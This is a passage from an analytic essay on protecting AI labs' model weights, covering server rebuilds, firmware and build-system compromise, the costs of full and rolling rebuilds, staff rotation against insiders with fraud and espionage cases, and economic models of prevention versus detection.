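Yih Huang and Arun Sood of George Mason University applied the same idea to internet servers and called it self-cleansing intrusion tolerance. Nagarajan and Sood's *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface* describes a system in which several virtual machines share the work of running a website. When one has been online for a set time, the system deletes it and starts a new one from a clean image while another takes its place. In one test, a replacement that took 44 seconds added 166 seconds to a password-guessing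 attack. In another, a server developed 68 security weaknesses, such as files that ordinary users could alter, over 32 days of use, but only six over four hours. These were small tests with ready-made attacks and a home computer. Sood also had a company, SCIT Labs, that worked on the technology.

In Dark Reading's *New Intrusion Tolerance Technology Treats Attacks as Inevitable*, Sood said the method suited short transactions, such as web applications, but not media streaming. His team's demonstration took one server offline every 45 seconds. Training an AI model takes weeks or months, so the method suits it poorly, although a training run can resume from a saved copy.

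Cloud engineers arrived at similar advice, which Justin Smith of the software company Pivotal summed up in 2016 as "rotate, repave, repair". He advised companies to replace their passwords and keys every few minutes or hours, rebuild every server from a known good state every few hours, and install security fixes within hours of their release. Rebuilding alone isn't enough, because an intruder can get back into a fresh server with an old password or through an unfixed flaw.

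### What American standards require

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes this approach in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security measures for government systems, now in Revision 5. Under measure SI-14, an organisation chooses components that start in a known state and shuts them down at the end of each session or at a frequency it sets, according to the copy on myctrl.tools.

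A companion publication, SP 800-172, covers sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' systems. Its 2021 edition, NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI*, required an organisation to refresh chosen systems "from a known, trusted state", again at a frequency it chose. NIST pointed out that this way the organisation doesn't have to work out whether an attacker has compromised those systems, which is often difficult. It didn't specify a number of days, but advised refreshing them often enough to stop an attack from spreading and not so often that they become unstable.

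The final draft of the next revision, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), split this into separate requirements for short-lived components and for the trusted sources that supply them, but still let the organisation set the frequency. The finished Revision 3 (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) replaced the 2021 edition in May 2026.

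These publications put little pressure on AI labs. A lab that handles no such government information can ignore them, and Pillitteri and Ross don't expect agencies to select every requirement. However, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), the law firm Wiley advised contractors to plan for the new measures before the Department of War adopts them.

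### What a rebuild cleans, layer by layer

An AI lab has many layers of equipment and software, from employees' laptops to the clusters of accelerators (specialised chips) that train its models. A rebuild cleans some of them much better than others.

| Layer | What a rebuild removes | What can survive or return |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops | Hidden programs and altered system files | Browser extensions and login sessions that sync from online accounts |
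| Identity system, which checks logins and grants access | Malware on the login servers | Accounts the intruder created, if staff copy the old list |
| Code repository | Malware on the server that stores the code | Malicious changes to the code itself |
| Build system, which turns code into working programs | Tampering with the build machines | Compromised build tools and outside software packages |
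| Cluster software, which runs jobs on the accelerators | Altered operating systems and job schedulers | Old settings, software images and service passwords |
| Firmware, the built-in software of chips and devices | Usually nothing, unless the lab rewrites it separately | Malware in motherboards, drives, network cards and management chips |
| Stored models and data | Nothing | Poisoned data, altered weights, and files that run code when opened |

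A lab should rebuild its identity system first. If it rebuilds 10,000 laptops and connects them to a login server that an intruder still controls, the intruder may be able to sign in to all of them. The build system should come next because it produces software for everything else.

A lab can't throw away its code and start again, so it has to search the code for malicious changes. With a reliable record of who made and approved each change, it can start with changes linked to accounts the intruder may have used. But a lab changes its code all the time, and a single line that weakens a login check can look like an honest mistake.

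Stored models can also bring malware back. Files in some common formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when opened, so a saved model could infect a newly cleaned cluster. The lab can avoid this by converting its models to a format that holds only numbers.

Poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered to make a model misbehave, is a much harder problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of lab security, calls reliable detection of malicious content an open research problem. A lab that keeps an offline cryptographic fingerprint of each saved copy of a model's weights can detect later changes to them, but not interference during training. Rebuilding a model from scratch means paying for its training again.

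### Malware that survives reinstallation

An ordinary reinstallation replaces the software on a machine's disk but not the machine's firmware. In 2018 the security company ESET reported that a Russian hacking group had hidden malware called LoJax in motherboard firmware, where it could survive both a new operating system and a new disk. In 2021 researchers described malware in the management chip of HP servers that blocked firmware updates and falsely reported that they had succeeded. A lab could rebuild such a server, see no errors and wrongly conclude that it was clean.

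In 2021, NIST counted reinstalling firmware as part of a full refresh. Ross and Pillitteri also recommended checking that each firmware update is genuine and blocking unauthorised programs from changing the firmware. These measures are most useful on a new machine. If an intruder may already have altered the firmware, the lab can't rely on what it reports about itself and may have to read the chip with separate equipment.

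Checking the firmware on every server would be slow but possible. At eight accelerators per server, 100,000 accelerators fill 12,500 servers. If checking one chip in each server took an hour, a team of 50 technicians would need about six weeks, and each server has many other chips with firmware. The draft SL5 standard would reduce the risk by requiring accelerators that handle weights to run only signed code, but Thiergart and colleagues found that current accelerators still fall short of what the researchers want.

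Replacing a machine can be easier than proving it clean. In May 2023 Barracuda Networks, which sells email-filtering appliances, discovered that hackers had been exploiting a flaw in them since October 2022. It sent out a fix within days, but on 6 June it told customers to replace every compromised appliance immediately, whatever fixes they had installed.

Mandiant investigated the attack and linked the hackers to China. The hackers had responded to the fix by changing their malware and adding new ways to keep their access. On some high-priority targets, they placed a backdoor where it would be saved with the appliance's settings. A customer who loaded those settings onto a new replacement could infect it.

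A lab could afford to replace its network appliances, which are also where the BRICKSTORM hackers tended to hide. It couldn't afford to replace a whole cluster, since 100,000 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $3 billion.

### Where does the clean copy come from?

If an intruder has altered the copy that the lab installs from, the rebuild spreads the intruder's malware to every machine. Castro and Liskov kept their software on a write-protected disk, and Ross and Pillitteri give write-once media and offline storage as examples of trusted sources. In a 2020 draft that it later withdrew, NIST also recommended logging every attempt to change the trusted copy and, in some cases, requiring two people to approve a change. The explanation in the 2021 edition leaves this out, but it is good advice for a lab because the trusted copy is an attractive target.

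Old backups are a poor source for a rebuild. BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average. If their chance of discovery was the same every day, a year-old backup would predate the break-in only about 60% of the time. To be 90% sure, the victim would need a backup about two and a half years old, and software of that age has many known flaws. A lab would do better to rebuild its current software from source code, but then it has to trust its build tools.

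Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the danger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that turns source code, which people can read, into instructions that a machine can run. Programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the previous version. Thompson altered a compiler so that it did two things:

1. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password.
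2. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both of these alterations to the new version.

He could then delete the changes from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but each new version of the compiler would still contain the backdoor. A lab that rebuilt everything from clean source code with such a compiler would reinstall the backdoor.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed a remedy called diverse double-compiling, which requires a second compiler from different developers. The lab compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then compiles the same source code again with the resulting program. The final program should match the suspect compiler exactly. If it doesn't, the suspect compiler may contain something that isn't in its source code. The second compiler can have other faults, as long as it doesn't have the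 same backdoor.

This works only if the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Build tools often prevent that by inserting details such as the date or a folder name. Debian and other software projects have worked on reproducible builds, which remove these differences so that separate people can build the same program and compare the results. Neither remedy can find a backdoor in the source code itself. Accelerator makers also supply some of their software without its source code, so a lab can't use either remedy to check it.

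The Russian hackers who broke into SolarWinds used a simpler method than Thompson's. Their malware waited on a build machine until the company compiled Orion, swapped one source file for an altered copy, and then restored the original. The code the developers saw remained clean, and as many as 18,000 customers received the backdoor.

SolarWinds then redesigned its build system. It began building its software in parallel in separate environments and comparing the results before release, so an attacker would have to make the same change in every environment to avoid detection. But the comparison would miss a compromised package from outside if all the environments used it. SolarWinds also started creating build machines for a single job and deleting them afterwards, which makes it much harder for malware to persist until the next build.

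### What would a full stop cost?

The safest rebuild stops everything at once. If a lab has 100,000 accelerators and an hour of each is worth $2, leaving them all idle costs $4.8 million a day. The table is based on a rebuild of three to five days, the same length as the disconnection in CISA's eviction guidance. It also shows the chance that an intruder finishes copying a model's weights before the next rebuild, if the intruder arrives on a random day and needs 23 days to copy them.

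| Rebuilds | Idle days a year | Cost of idle accelerators a year | Chance that the theft succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 3–5 | $14–24 million | 94% |
| Every three months | 12–20 | $58–96 million | 75% |
| Every month | 36–60 | $173–288 million | 24% |

Whether rebuilding is worthwhile depends on how much the lab would lose from a theft. Suppose the loss is $1 billion, a break-in happens once every two years on average, and the lab starts the year without an intruder. Rebuilding every three months would lower the year's chance of theft from about 39% to 31%. That reduces the expected loss by about $80 million, which is close to the cost of the idle accelerators. Rebuilding would also remove intruders who were waiting for later models, so these figures understate its value.

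These estimates probably understate the cost as well. CISA's was for office networks, and nobody seems to have published one for an AI cluster. At $2 per accelerator-hour, a 30-day rebuild would cost a lab with 100,000 accelerators $144 million in idle hardware alone, and a lab with a million would pay ten times as much. The $2 doesn't include engineers' time, lost customers or the harm of falling behind a competitor. Monthly rebuilds would stop the lab's work for 10% to 16% of the year.

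### Rebuilding a few machines at a time

A rolling rebuild costs much less than a full stop because most machines keep working. If each server is out of use for four hours, cleaning all 100,000 accelerators costs $800,000 in lost computing. A lab that always had 2% of its accelerators out of use for cleaning would clean them all about every eight days, at a cost of $35 million a year. FlipIt's rule that resets must be frequent enough to make attacks unprofitable would probably require close to this pace, which full stops could not match.

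*Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (2008) describes a way to make the switch faster, in which the operator cleans spare machines in advance and then moves the service onto them. The spares add to the expense. By the formula in *The Bedrock of Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2022), a service like Castro and Liskov's, which needs four machines to withstand one compromised machine, needs six if another may be out for recovery at the same time. The operator also wastes some work by cleaning healthy machines along with infected ones.

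The main weakness of a rolling rebuild is that an intruder can move from machines the lab hasn't cleaned to machines it has already cleaned. Suppose an intruder controls ten servers and, from each one, has a one-in-five chance of getting into a rebuilt server before the lab cleans the old one. The rolling rebuild then has only an 11% chance of removing the intruder completely. A full stop avoids this if every machine stays disconnected until the lab has cleaned them all.

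A lab can get some of the same protection by setting up a new network with its own login system and new passwords. It rebuilds each machine before moving it there, and the new network accepts no connections from the old one. But the lab still has to copy over its code, models and data, and any of these could carry malware, as Barracuda's saved settings did. Employees would also have to work on both networks for weeks, and one person who reused an old password could let the intruder in.

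The system that installs the clean software and the administrators who run it need the strongest protection. An intruder who controls the system can infect each machine as the lab rebuilds it. An administrator recruited by a spy service will receive a clean laptop, a new password and access to the new network along with everyone else.

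## Does rotating staff stop a recruited insider?

Rebuilding every machine a lab owns does not remove a spy on its staff. Rotating staff takes away the access that made the spy worth recruiting, even if nobody suspects them. A successor takes over the spy's files, accounts and routines, and may notice something odd, such as a nightly job that copies data for no clear reason.

Under mandatory leave, an employee is away for a week or two and then returns to the same job, so the measure relies almost entirely on what the stand-in notices. A two-person rule requires a colleague to approve sensitive actions, such as exporting model weights, and it works from the employee's first day. Repeated vetting rechecks an employee's finances, travel and foreign contacts for changes since the lab hired them. The draft SL5 standard has tiers of vetting for different posts.

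### What banks have found

Most of the experience with rotation and leave comes from banks. In *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), the US Federal Reserve advised banks to keep employees in sensitive positions away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year. It reasoned that most embezzlers have to be present all the time to keep a fraud going. It also wanted banks to block remote access during the absence, since employees who can log in can still carry out their duties.

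For example, a clerk who pockets one customer's payment may cover the gap with the next customer's, and then has to cover that gap too. If a colleague handles the payments for two weeks, the accounts stop adding up.

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), has the newest large set of figures, drawn from 2,402 cases in 143 countries. It counts job rotation and mandatory leave as a single control, which was in place in 27% of the cases. The table compares this control with some of the others in the study.

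| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job rotation or mandatory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
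| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

Victims with rotation or leave lost about half as much as those without, and found the fraud four months sooner. But roughly the same is true of victims with a code of conduct, even though a written code can't detect fraud by itself. Well-run organisations probably have codes, audits and rotation together, so the figures can't show which of them reduced the losses. They support only the claim on ACFE's summary page, that the controls are "associated with" lower losses and quicker detection. The ACFE report itself goes further and credits controls with reducing losses by 37% on average.

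Organisation size may also explain some of the gap in losses, since 32% of organisations with at least 100 employees had rotation or leave, compared with 8% of smaller ones. But it probably explains little, because the median loss was between $100,000 and $126,000 in every size group.

The study also leaves out undiscovered frauds, and this could make rotation look worse than it is. If a successor uncovers a ten-year fraud that would otherwise have stayed hidden, the data for organisations that rotate staff will include one more long and expensive fraud.

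Fraudsters who had worked for the victim organisation for less than a year took a median of $50,000, compared with $200,000 for those who had worked there for more than ten years. This fits the idea that insiders become more dangerous over time. But long-serving employees also tend to be more senior, and rotating staff doesn't reduce how long they have been at the organisation.

Checks at hiring missed most of these people. The victims had run a background check on 64% of the fraudsters, and 88% of those checks raised no concerns. The checks may still be useful, because these figures leave out applicants whom employers rejected after a bad check and who never had the chance to steal. But the figures suggest that a lab also needs some way to catch employees who turn dishonest after they are hired.

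### Copying a file needs no upkeep

Unlike an embezzler, a spy who copies a file has no accounts to keep balanced. If an administrator copies the weights on Tuesday and goes on leave on Wednesday, the stand-in may find nothing wrong. Only a record of the copying would reveal the theft.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced his indictment, which accused him of taking them while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account over about a year. Moving him to another team during that year might have limited what he took, but it wouldn't have recovered the files he already had.

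Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China. A lab that uses mandatory leave as a check therefore needs better evidence of who is in the building than badge records.

A spy service that loses one insider can also turn to another. The Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes an alleged plot to pass information about Twitter's users to Saudi officials. One employee, Ahmad Abouammo, left Twitter in May 2015. Prosecutors say the other, Ali Alzabarah, began looking up users' private data that month and continued for about six months. Few labs would rotate staff often enough to interrupt a six-month effort like his. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, while Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia and has never stood trial.

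Listening in on a lab's research is closer to fraud, because the spy has to keep attending meetings to follow the work. Rotation should help more against this kind of spying, but how much depends on when the intelligence service recruits its people.

### More people get a turn

Rotation conflicts with the advice of those RAND experts who wanted far fewer people to have access to the weights, because every change of staff gives new people access.

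Suppose 30 people can reach the weights and 1% of the lab's staff already work for a foreign service, which is the peak share in Dean's forecast. The chance that at least one of the 30 is a spy is 26%. If the lab replaces all 30 every two years, 90 people will hold the posts over six years, and the chance that at least one of them is a spy rises to 60%. Each spy has less time in the post, but there are more spies on average, so the expected total time that spies spend in these posts stays the same.

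Rotation works better if the service recruits people after they get the post, because each newcomer starts out honest. Suppose the service recruits 1% of the people in these posts each year. Over six years without rotation, recruited staff hold an average of about 3% of the posts. Rotation every two years lowers this to 1%. But the service still recruits just as many people, and each of them could copy the weights on the day they are recruited.

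| What the spy wants | The spy joins the lab already recruited | The service recruits someone in the post |
|---|---|---|
| To listen for years | Rotation makes no difference on average | Rotation cuts the listening time by about two-thirds |
| To copy the weights once | Rotation gives more spies the chance | Rotation makes no difference |

These results don't account for anything a successor might notice. They also assume that people who leave a sensitive post lose the access that came with it and don't move to another sensitive post.

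### Could rotation give a spy a better job?

The CIA routinely moved its officers between posts, but this didn't stop Aldrich Ames, who began spying for the Soviet Union in 1985. The agency posted him to Rome, brought him back to headquarters, and in 1990 moved him to its Counterintelligence Center, where he could learn about operations against the service that was paying him. Repeated vetting didn't catch him either, as he passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

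A spy who moved from one research team to another in an AI lab would learn the secrets of both. The lab can reduce this risk by moving people from sensitive posts to less sensitive ones, and by vetting them again before any move to a more sensitive post. But an ambitious researcher may see a compulsory move to less important work as a punishment and leave for a competitor, taking what they know with them.

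Rotation also wastes skill. If a newcomer works at half speed for the first six months and moves on after two years, the lab loses an eighth of the work from that post. Across 30 posts, the loss equals the work of nearly four people at full speed.

One reasonable reply to these objections is that a lab could rotate a fixed group of 40 vetted people through the 30 posts, which would hold the chance of including a spy at 33% instead of 60%. The members would keep their skills, and each would regularly take over a colleague's work and could spot irregularities in it. But a spy in the group would return after each break, so this version loses some of the benefit of cutting off access.

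The lab could also keep its researchers in place and rotate only the staff who manage logins, keys and backups or approve data transfers. These staff have broad access, and a colleague with similar training could probably take over within weeks. Their work also leaves more for a successor to check than a researcher's does, such as accounts nobody can explain or a rule that lets one machine through the firewall.

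A two-person rule protects the weights better than rotating staff does, because it can stop a spy from copying them on the first day. If 1% of staff are spies and the lab pairs people at random, both members of a pair will be spies about once in 10,000 pairings. Frequently changing the pairs makes it harder for a spy to befriend a partner who then approves requests without reading them. This kind of rotation is easy to do, since nobody has to learn a new job.

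Mandatory leave is also fairly cheap, because most employees take holidays anyway. A lab would need to suspend the absent person's accounts and building pass, and have somebody else do their work. Any attempt to use a suspended account would be worth investigating, whether it came from the employee or from a hacker with a stolen password. But an employee who was only listening would lose just 4% of the year to a two-week leave.

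### When an insider helps the hackers

An insider can help an attacker without stealing anything. In *Stealthy Attacks Meets Insider Threats* (2015), Feng, Zheng and colleagues added a third player to the FlipIt game, an insider who sells information to the attacker. The defender chooses a strategy first, and the attacker and the insider respond to it.

The equilibrium of the two-player game gives an idea of how much such help could matter. When a reset costs the lab 0.1 and an attack costs the spy service 0.2, an intruder is in control 25% of the time. If an insider's information cut the cost of an attack by a quarter, the intruder would be in control 33% of the time, and the lab would have to reset its systems 3.3 times a year instead of 2.5. If it cut the cost by half, the intruder would be in control half the time and the lab's payoff would fall to zero.

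Rotating staff would stop the insider from supplying new information, but attacks would stay easy until what the insider had already sold went out of date. That can happen overnight for a password, but it may take years for a description of how the lab's network is structured.

The insider Feng and colleagues describe wants money, so a lab could also respond by giving each employee less to sell or making a sale riskier. Neither measure would do as much to deter an employee if a foreign government were threatening their family. That employee might welcome a transfer, because it would give them an excuse to stop cooperating.

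### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research and the company's technical progress.

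On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, after OpenAI found a listening device in a conference room. The criminal complaint alleges that he was near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it, and that he had asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms and calendars. After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television (Associated Press, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, ABC News, 2026).

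OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had used its own AI models to trace the device and had fired the employee. It had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting conversations or trying to, not with spying for a state. Judge Alex Tse first ordered him held as a flight risk, after prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November Tse granted him release on a $1 million bond. Tse cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

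In requesting bail, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors objected that the defence wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC. The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave the hearing date as 3 December. The charge remains unproven.

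If the account is true, moving the engineer to another team would probably have made little difference as long as he could still enter the building, because he had no authority to be in the room anyway. A locked door might have kept him out, and finding the recorder after two days limited what it could capture.

Unlike a copied file, a recorder that only stores sound requires somebody to come back for it. Mandatory leave could interrupt that kind of spying if the employee's pass also stopped working. A device that transmits sound would keep working while the employee was away.

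### False names and spy-catchers

Rotation is a poor defence against insiders who were dishonest before they arrived. Anthropic has disclosed that people seek jobs there under false identities, although this doesn't show that any of them was hired. The North Korean workers in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, so a yearly rotation would have come too late to affect most of them. Meeting applicants in person and checking their documents should stop more of these insiders than rotation would, and cost less.

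Labs are also recruiting people who know how spy services work. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board in 2024. The American Prospect quotes an Anthropic advertisement for an intelligence specialist whose work would include tracking "nation-state targeting of the AI sector". This recruitment shows that the labs take the threat seriously, but there is no public evidence of how many spies they have caught.

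A lab could hire several such specialists for what it would lose by rotating 30 people every two years. The specialists could look closely at a few employees who had behaved strangely, instead of moving everyone on a fixed date. But they could also suspect people because of their nationality, which would be unfair and might drive away researchers the lab needs. And an investigator who knows whom the lab suspects would be extremely useful to a spy service, as Ames was, so the lab has good reason to apply rotation and the two-person rule to these specialists too.

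## What does making entry harder still buy?

Eviction, rebuilding and staff rotation deal with attackers who are already inside, and all three work better if attackers rarely get in. There are several arguments for prevention, but some of them support barriers inside the lab more than stronger defenses against entry.

### Intruders who can come straight back

In late April 2026 the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into Canvas, an online teaching platform, through a known flaw, and 8,800 educational organisations faced the theft of their data. Eight days later the group used the same flaw again because nobody had fixed it, according to Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk*. An eviction like the one CISA planned for the SolarWinds victims, which takes a network offline for three to five days, gains the victim very little if the intruder can return in eight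 days.

A competent eviction includes closing the route the intruder used. The lab may not have known about that route before the intrusion, so catching one intruder can make it easier to keep out the next.

That reply is convincing for a gang with only one way in, but weaker for a state intelligence service, which may have other ways ready before it loses the first. A lab that removes intruders quickly therefore still needs barriers that slow each return.

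### Fewer weak attackers to deal with

Ordinary preventive measures work best against ordinary attackers, and AI is increasing their number. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that relatively unsophisticated criminals had started using AI to hack profitably, partly by making and selling ransomware that AI wrote. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

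Keeping criminals out also helps a lab find spies. A lab might have 20 break-ins a year, 19 by criminals and one by a spy service. If better logins and faster software updates stop 90% of the criminals' break-ins but only 10% of the spies', the lab has about three a year left to investigate, and the chance that any one of them is the work of spies rises from 5% to 32%. Its analysts can then treat each one as serious.

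But most alarms don't come from attackers. The 100 false alarms a day in the earlier example came from harmless activity, and keeping criminals out wouldn't reduce that number. A lab near SL3 has also presumably bought most of the measures that stop criminals, so this argument is a stronger reason to maintain existing spending on prevention than to increase it.

### If one theft is enough

Evicting a thief protects the lab's next model, but that protection matters much less if the thief can build the same model without stealing it. A stolen model that doubled the speed of a rival's research would let the rival do a year's work in six months, and the lab couldn't take that help away. Faster removal also does little to prevent a first theft when copying is quick, as the calculation with irrecoverable theft showed.

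Delay is valuable here too, because even a state that is certain to get in eventually may get in too late. If a lab expects a break-in every two years on average, it has a 37% chance of getting through the next two years without one. Halving the rate of break-ins raises that chance to 61%. The increase would be worth a lot to a lab that expected the next two years to decide who leads in AI.

One reply is that the thief still needs chips to run the model, and that the lab has the same model and will soon have a better one. The theft speeds up the thief's progress, but the thief may not catch up with the lab, so it still matters to prevent later thefts by removing intruders.

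A stronger reply is that this argument is about copying, and an attacker who gets in hasn't yet copied anything. A cap on outgoing data, or a rule that two people must approve any transfer of weights, can prevent the first theft as effectively as a better firewall.

### Barriers give detection time to work

Winn Schwartau, a security writer, put the relationship between barriers and detection into a formula in the 1990s. He calls it time-based security. A system is secure if

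P > D + R

where P is the time an attacker needs to get past the protection, D is the time the defender needs to detect the attack, and R is the time the defender needs to respond. A bank can buy a safe this way, by asking how long a thief with a cutting torch would take to open it and how soon the police would arrive.

Schwartau used the formula to argue against relying on barriers, an approach he dismissed in Times Higher Education as "fortress mentality". He reasoned that nobody can measure how long a firewall will hold, so a careful defender should assume that P is zero. That leaves the exposure time, D + R. If a jeweller's window breaks at one blow, the alarm sounds within a second and the police take two minutes to arrive, the exposure is 121 seconds. The jeweller should then ask how much a thief can carry off in that time.

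This is good advice for a jeweller, but a lab that takes months to notice a spy is exposed for long enough to lose everything. If P really is zero, no detector is fast enough to satisfy the formula.

The formula is more useful to a lab with some real protection time. Suppose an intruder needs a week to reach the weights and 23 days to copy them, so P is 30 days, and the lab needs five days to cut the intruder off after noticing. Detection takes 176 days on average, the figure implied by the median for espionage in 2025. The lab fails Schwartau's test because detection and response together take 181 days, far longer than P. But some intruders are found much sooner than average, and the lab stops the theft if it notices within the first 25 days. The table gives the chance of noticing in time, assuming the same chance of discovery every day, and compares it with the chance at a lab where the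 intruder needs only six days in total.

| Change | Thefts stopped if P is 30 days | Thefts stopped if P is 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0.6% |
| Double the protection time | 27% | 3.9% |
| Halve the detection time | 25% | 1.1% |
| Halve the response time | 14% | 2.0% |

In this calculation, doubling protection time always does slightly better than halving detection time, because the response then takes up a smaller share of the protection time. When protection time is short, halving detection time achieves almost nothing, since the thief has usually finished before the lab can act. Doubling protection time may also be the cheapest change, because most of it here is copying time, which a lab can double by halving the rate at which data may leave.

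Real thefts seem to fit the pessimistic case. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, turned Schwartau's idea into a game and looked for data to use in it. In 150 publicly reported incidents with an exact discovery time, discovery took 198 days on average. Only five incidents had an exact figure for how long the theft took, which ranged from two days to two months. Four of those five also had an exact discovery time, and in all four the theft came before discovery. Four incidents from before 2017 can't establish much, but they are consistent with the newer figures on dwell time.

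This argument gives only limited support to making entry harder, because protection time counts only from the moment the intruder does something the lab could notice. A spy service might spend six months looking for a flaw in a firewall by testing its own copy in its own building. That work costs the service money but adds no protection time. Barriers between the first hijacked account and the weights do add time, because the intruder has to attack them where the lab is watching.

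### Do the two kinds of spending help each other?

*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) models this question for an ordinary company that can buy a firewall, which blocks suspicious outsiders, and an intrusion detection system, which raises alarms for staff to investigate. Both tools make errors. A stricter firewall stops more hackers but also more customers. In the model, users decide whether to hack by weighing what they would gain against the penalty if caught.

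In this model, detection is worthwhile only if it catches a large enough share of hackers to deter the rest. The minimum share is the hacker's gain divided by the penalty, so with a gain of 8 and a penalty of 10, the system must catch at least 80%. A detector that catches a smaller share leads to more hacking, because staff don't check the users who set off no alarm until hacking has become common.

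A firm that runs both a firewall and a detector on their default settings can do worse than a firm with only one, because the tools can interfere with each other. Careful tuning removes this conflict, and the tools then either make each other more valuable or partly replace each other. They make each other more valuable only in firms that would not let outsiders in without any protection. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Cavusoglu (2009) published similar results two years later in *Configuration of and Interaction Between Information Security Technologies*.

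One finding, that a firm should loosen its firewall when it adds a well-tuned detector, favours moving effort from prevention to detection. In the 2007 example, the best firewall setting without a detector stops 55% of illegitimate outsiders. With a detector, the best setting stops 49% but wrongly blocks fewer legitimate users. But where outside access brings little benefit, as in military systems, the best policy is to block all outsiders and use the detector for insiders. A server that stores weights seems much closer to a military system than to an online shop.

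Deterrence in the model depends on punishment, though, and Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu warned that detection is worth less where penalties are hard to enforce. A lab can rarely punish an intelligence officer in another country. The model also assumes that a hacker who is caught gains nothing, but a thief who has already copied the weights keeps them. If the gain exceeds the penalty, no detection rate will deter the thief. The model covers only a single round, so it leaves out the intruder who stays to steal the lab's next AI model.

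In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) made a formal case for reacting to attacks instead of trying to anticipate them. Their defender divides a fixed budget among the routes through a network, and each dollar spent on a route makes it more expensive to attack. After every attack, the defender sees which route the attacker took and shifts some money towards it. Barth and colleagues compared this defender with one who knows every route from the start but must divide the budget once and keep that division.

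Over enough attacks, the defender who learns does almost as well as the other defender. It can do much better if the other has misjudged what attackers want, since it wastes nothing on attacks that never come. The result holds only if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can move its budget without penalty.

An AI lab may fail the first condition. The learning defender spends nothing until the first attack, so the first attacker meets no defense. Barth and colleagues said that reacting is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. Their guarantee is also weaker when there are fewer attacks. With 100 equally defensible routes, their formula limits the attacker's average extra profit to about 5% of the defender's budget after 1,000 attacks. After ten attacks the limit is 104%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. A lab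 might see 1,000 attempts by criminals in a short time, but it will probably never see 1,000 by state services.

Their defender also responds by building barriers rather than removing intruders. The result is therefore a good reason to pay for monitoring that shows where to put barriers, but it provides little evidence about the value of removing intruders.

Under the same model, the best defence when only one thing in the network is worth stealing is to spend the whole budget on the narrowest set of routes that separates it from the outside. If the lab has 20 times as much to defend at its outer edge as at the ring around the weight servers, spending the budget at the inner ring makes an attack 20 times as expensive as spending it at the outer edge would. If attackers also want something on the office network, such as research notes, the lab has to divide its budget, because defending only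 the inner ring leaves the notes open to anyone.

In Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore's "iterated weakest link" model, waiting can be rational even when good defences are available. The defender faces several threats and decides in each round which to protect against. The attacker knows what each attack would cost and always picks the cheapest one still open. The defender is less certain of these costs and learns where it was weakest by being attacked there. Payment card fraud in Britain followed this pattern. Once shops and cash machines there checked the chip on a card, criminals took cloned cards to machines abroad that didn't, and fraud also moved to purchases made without the card.

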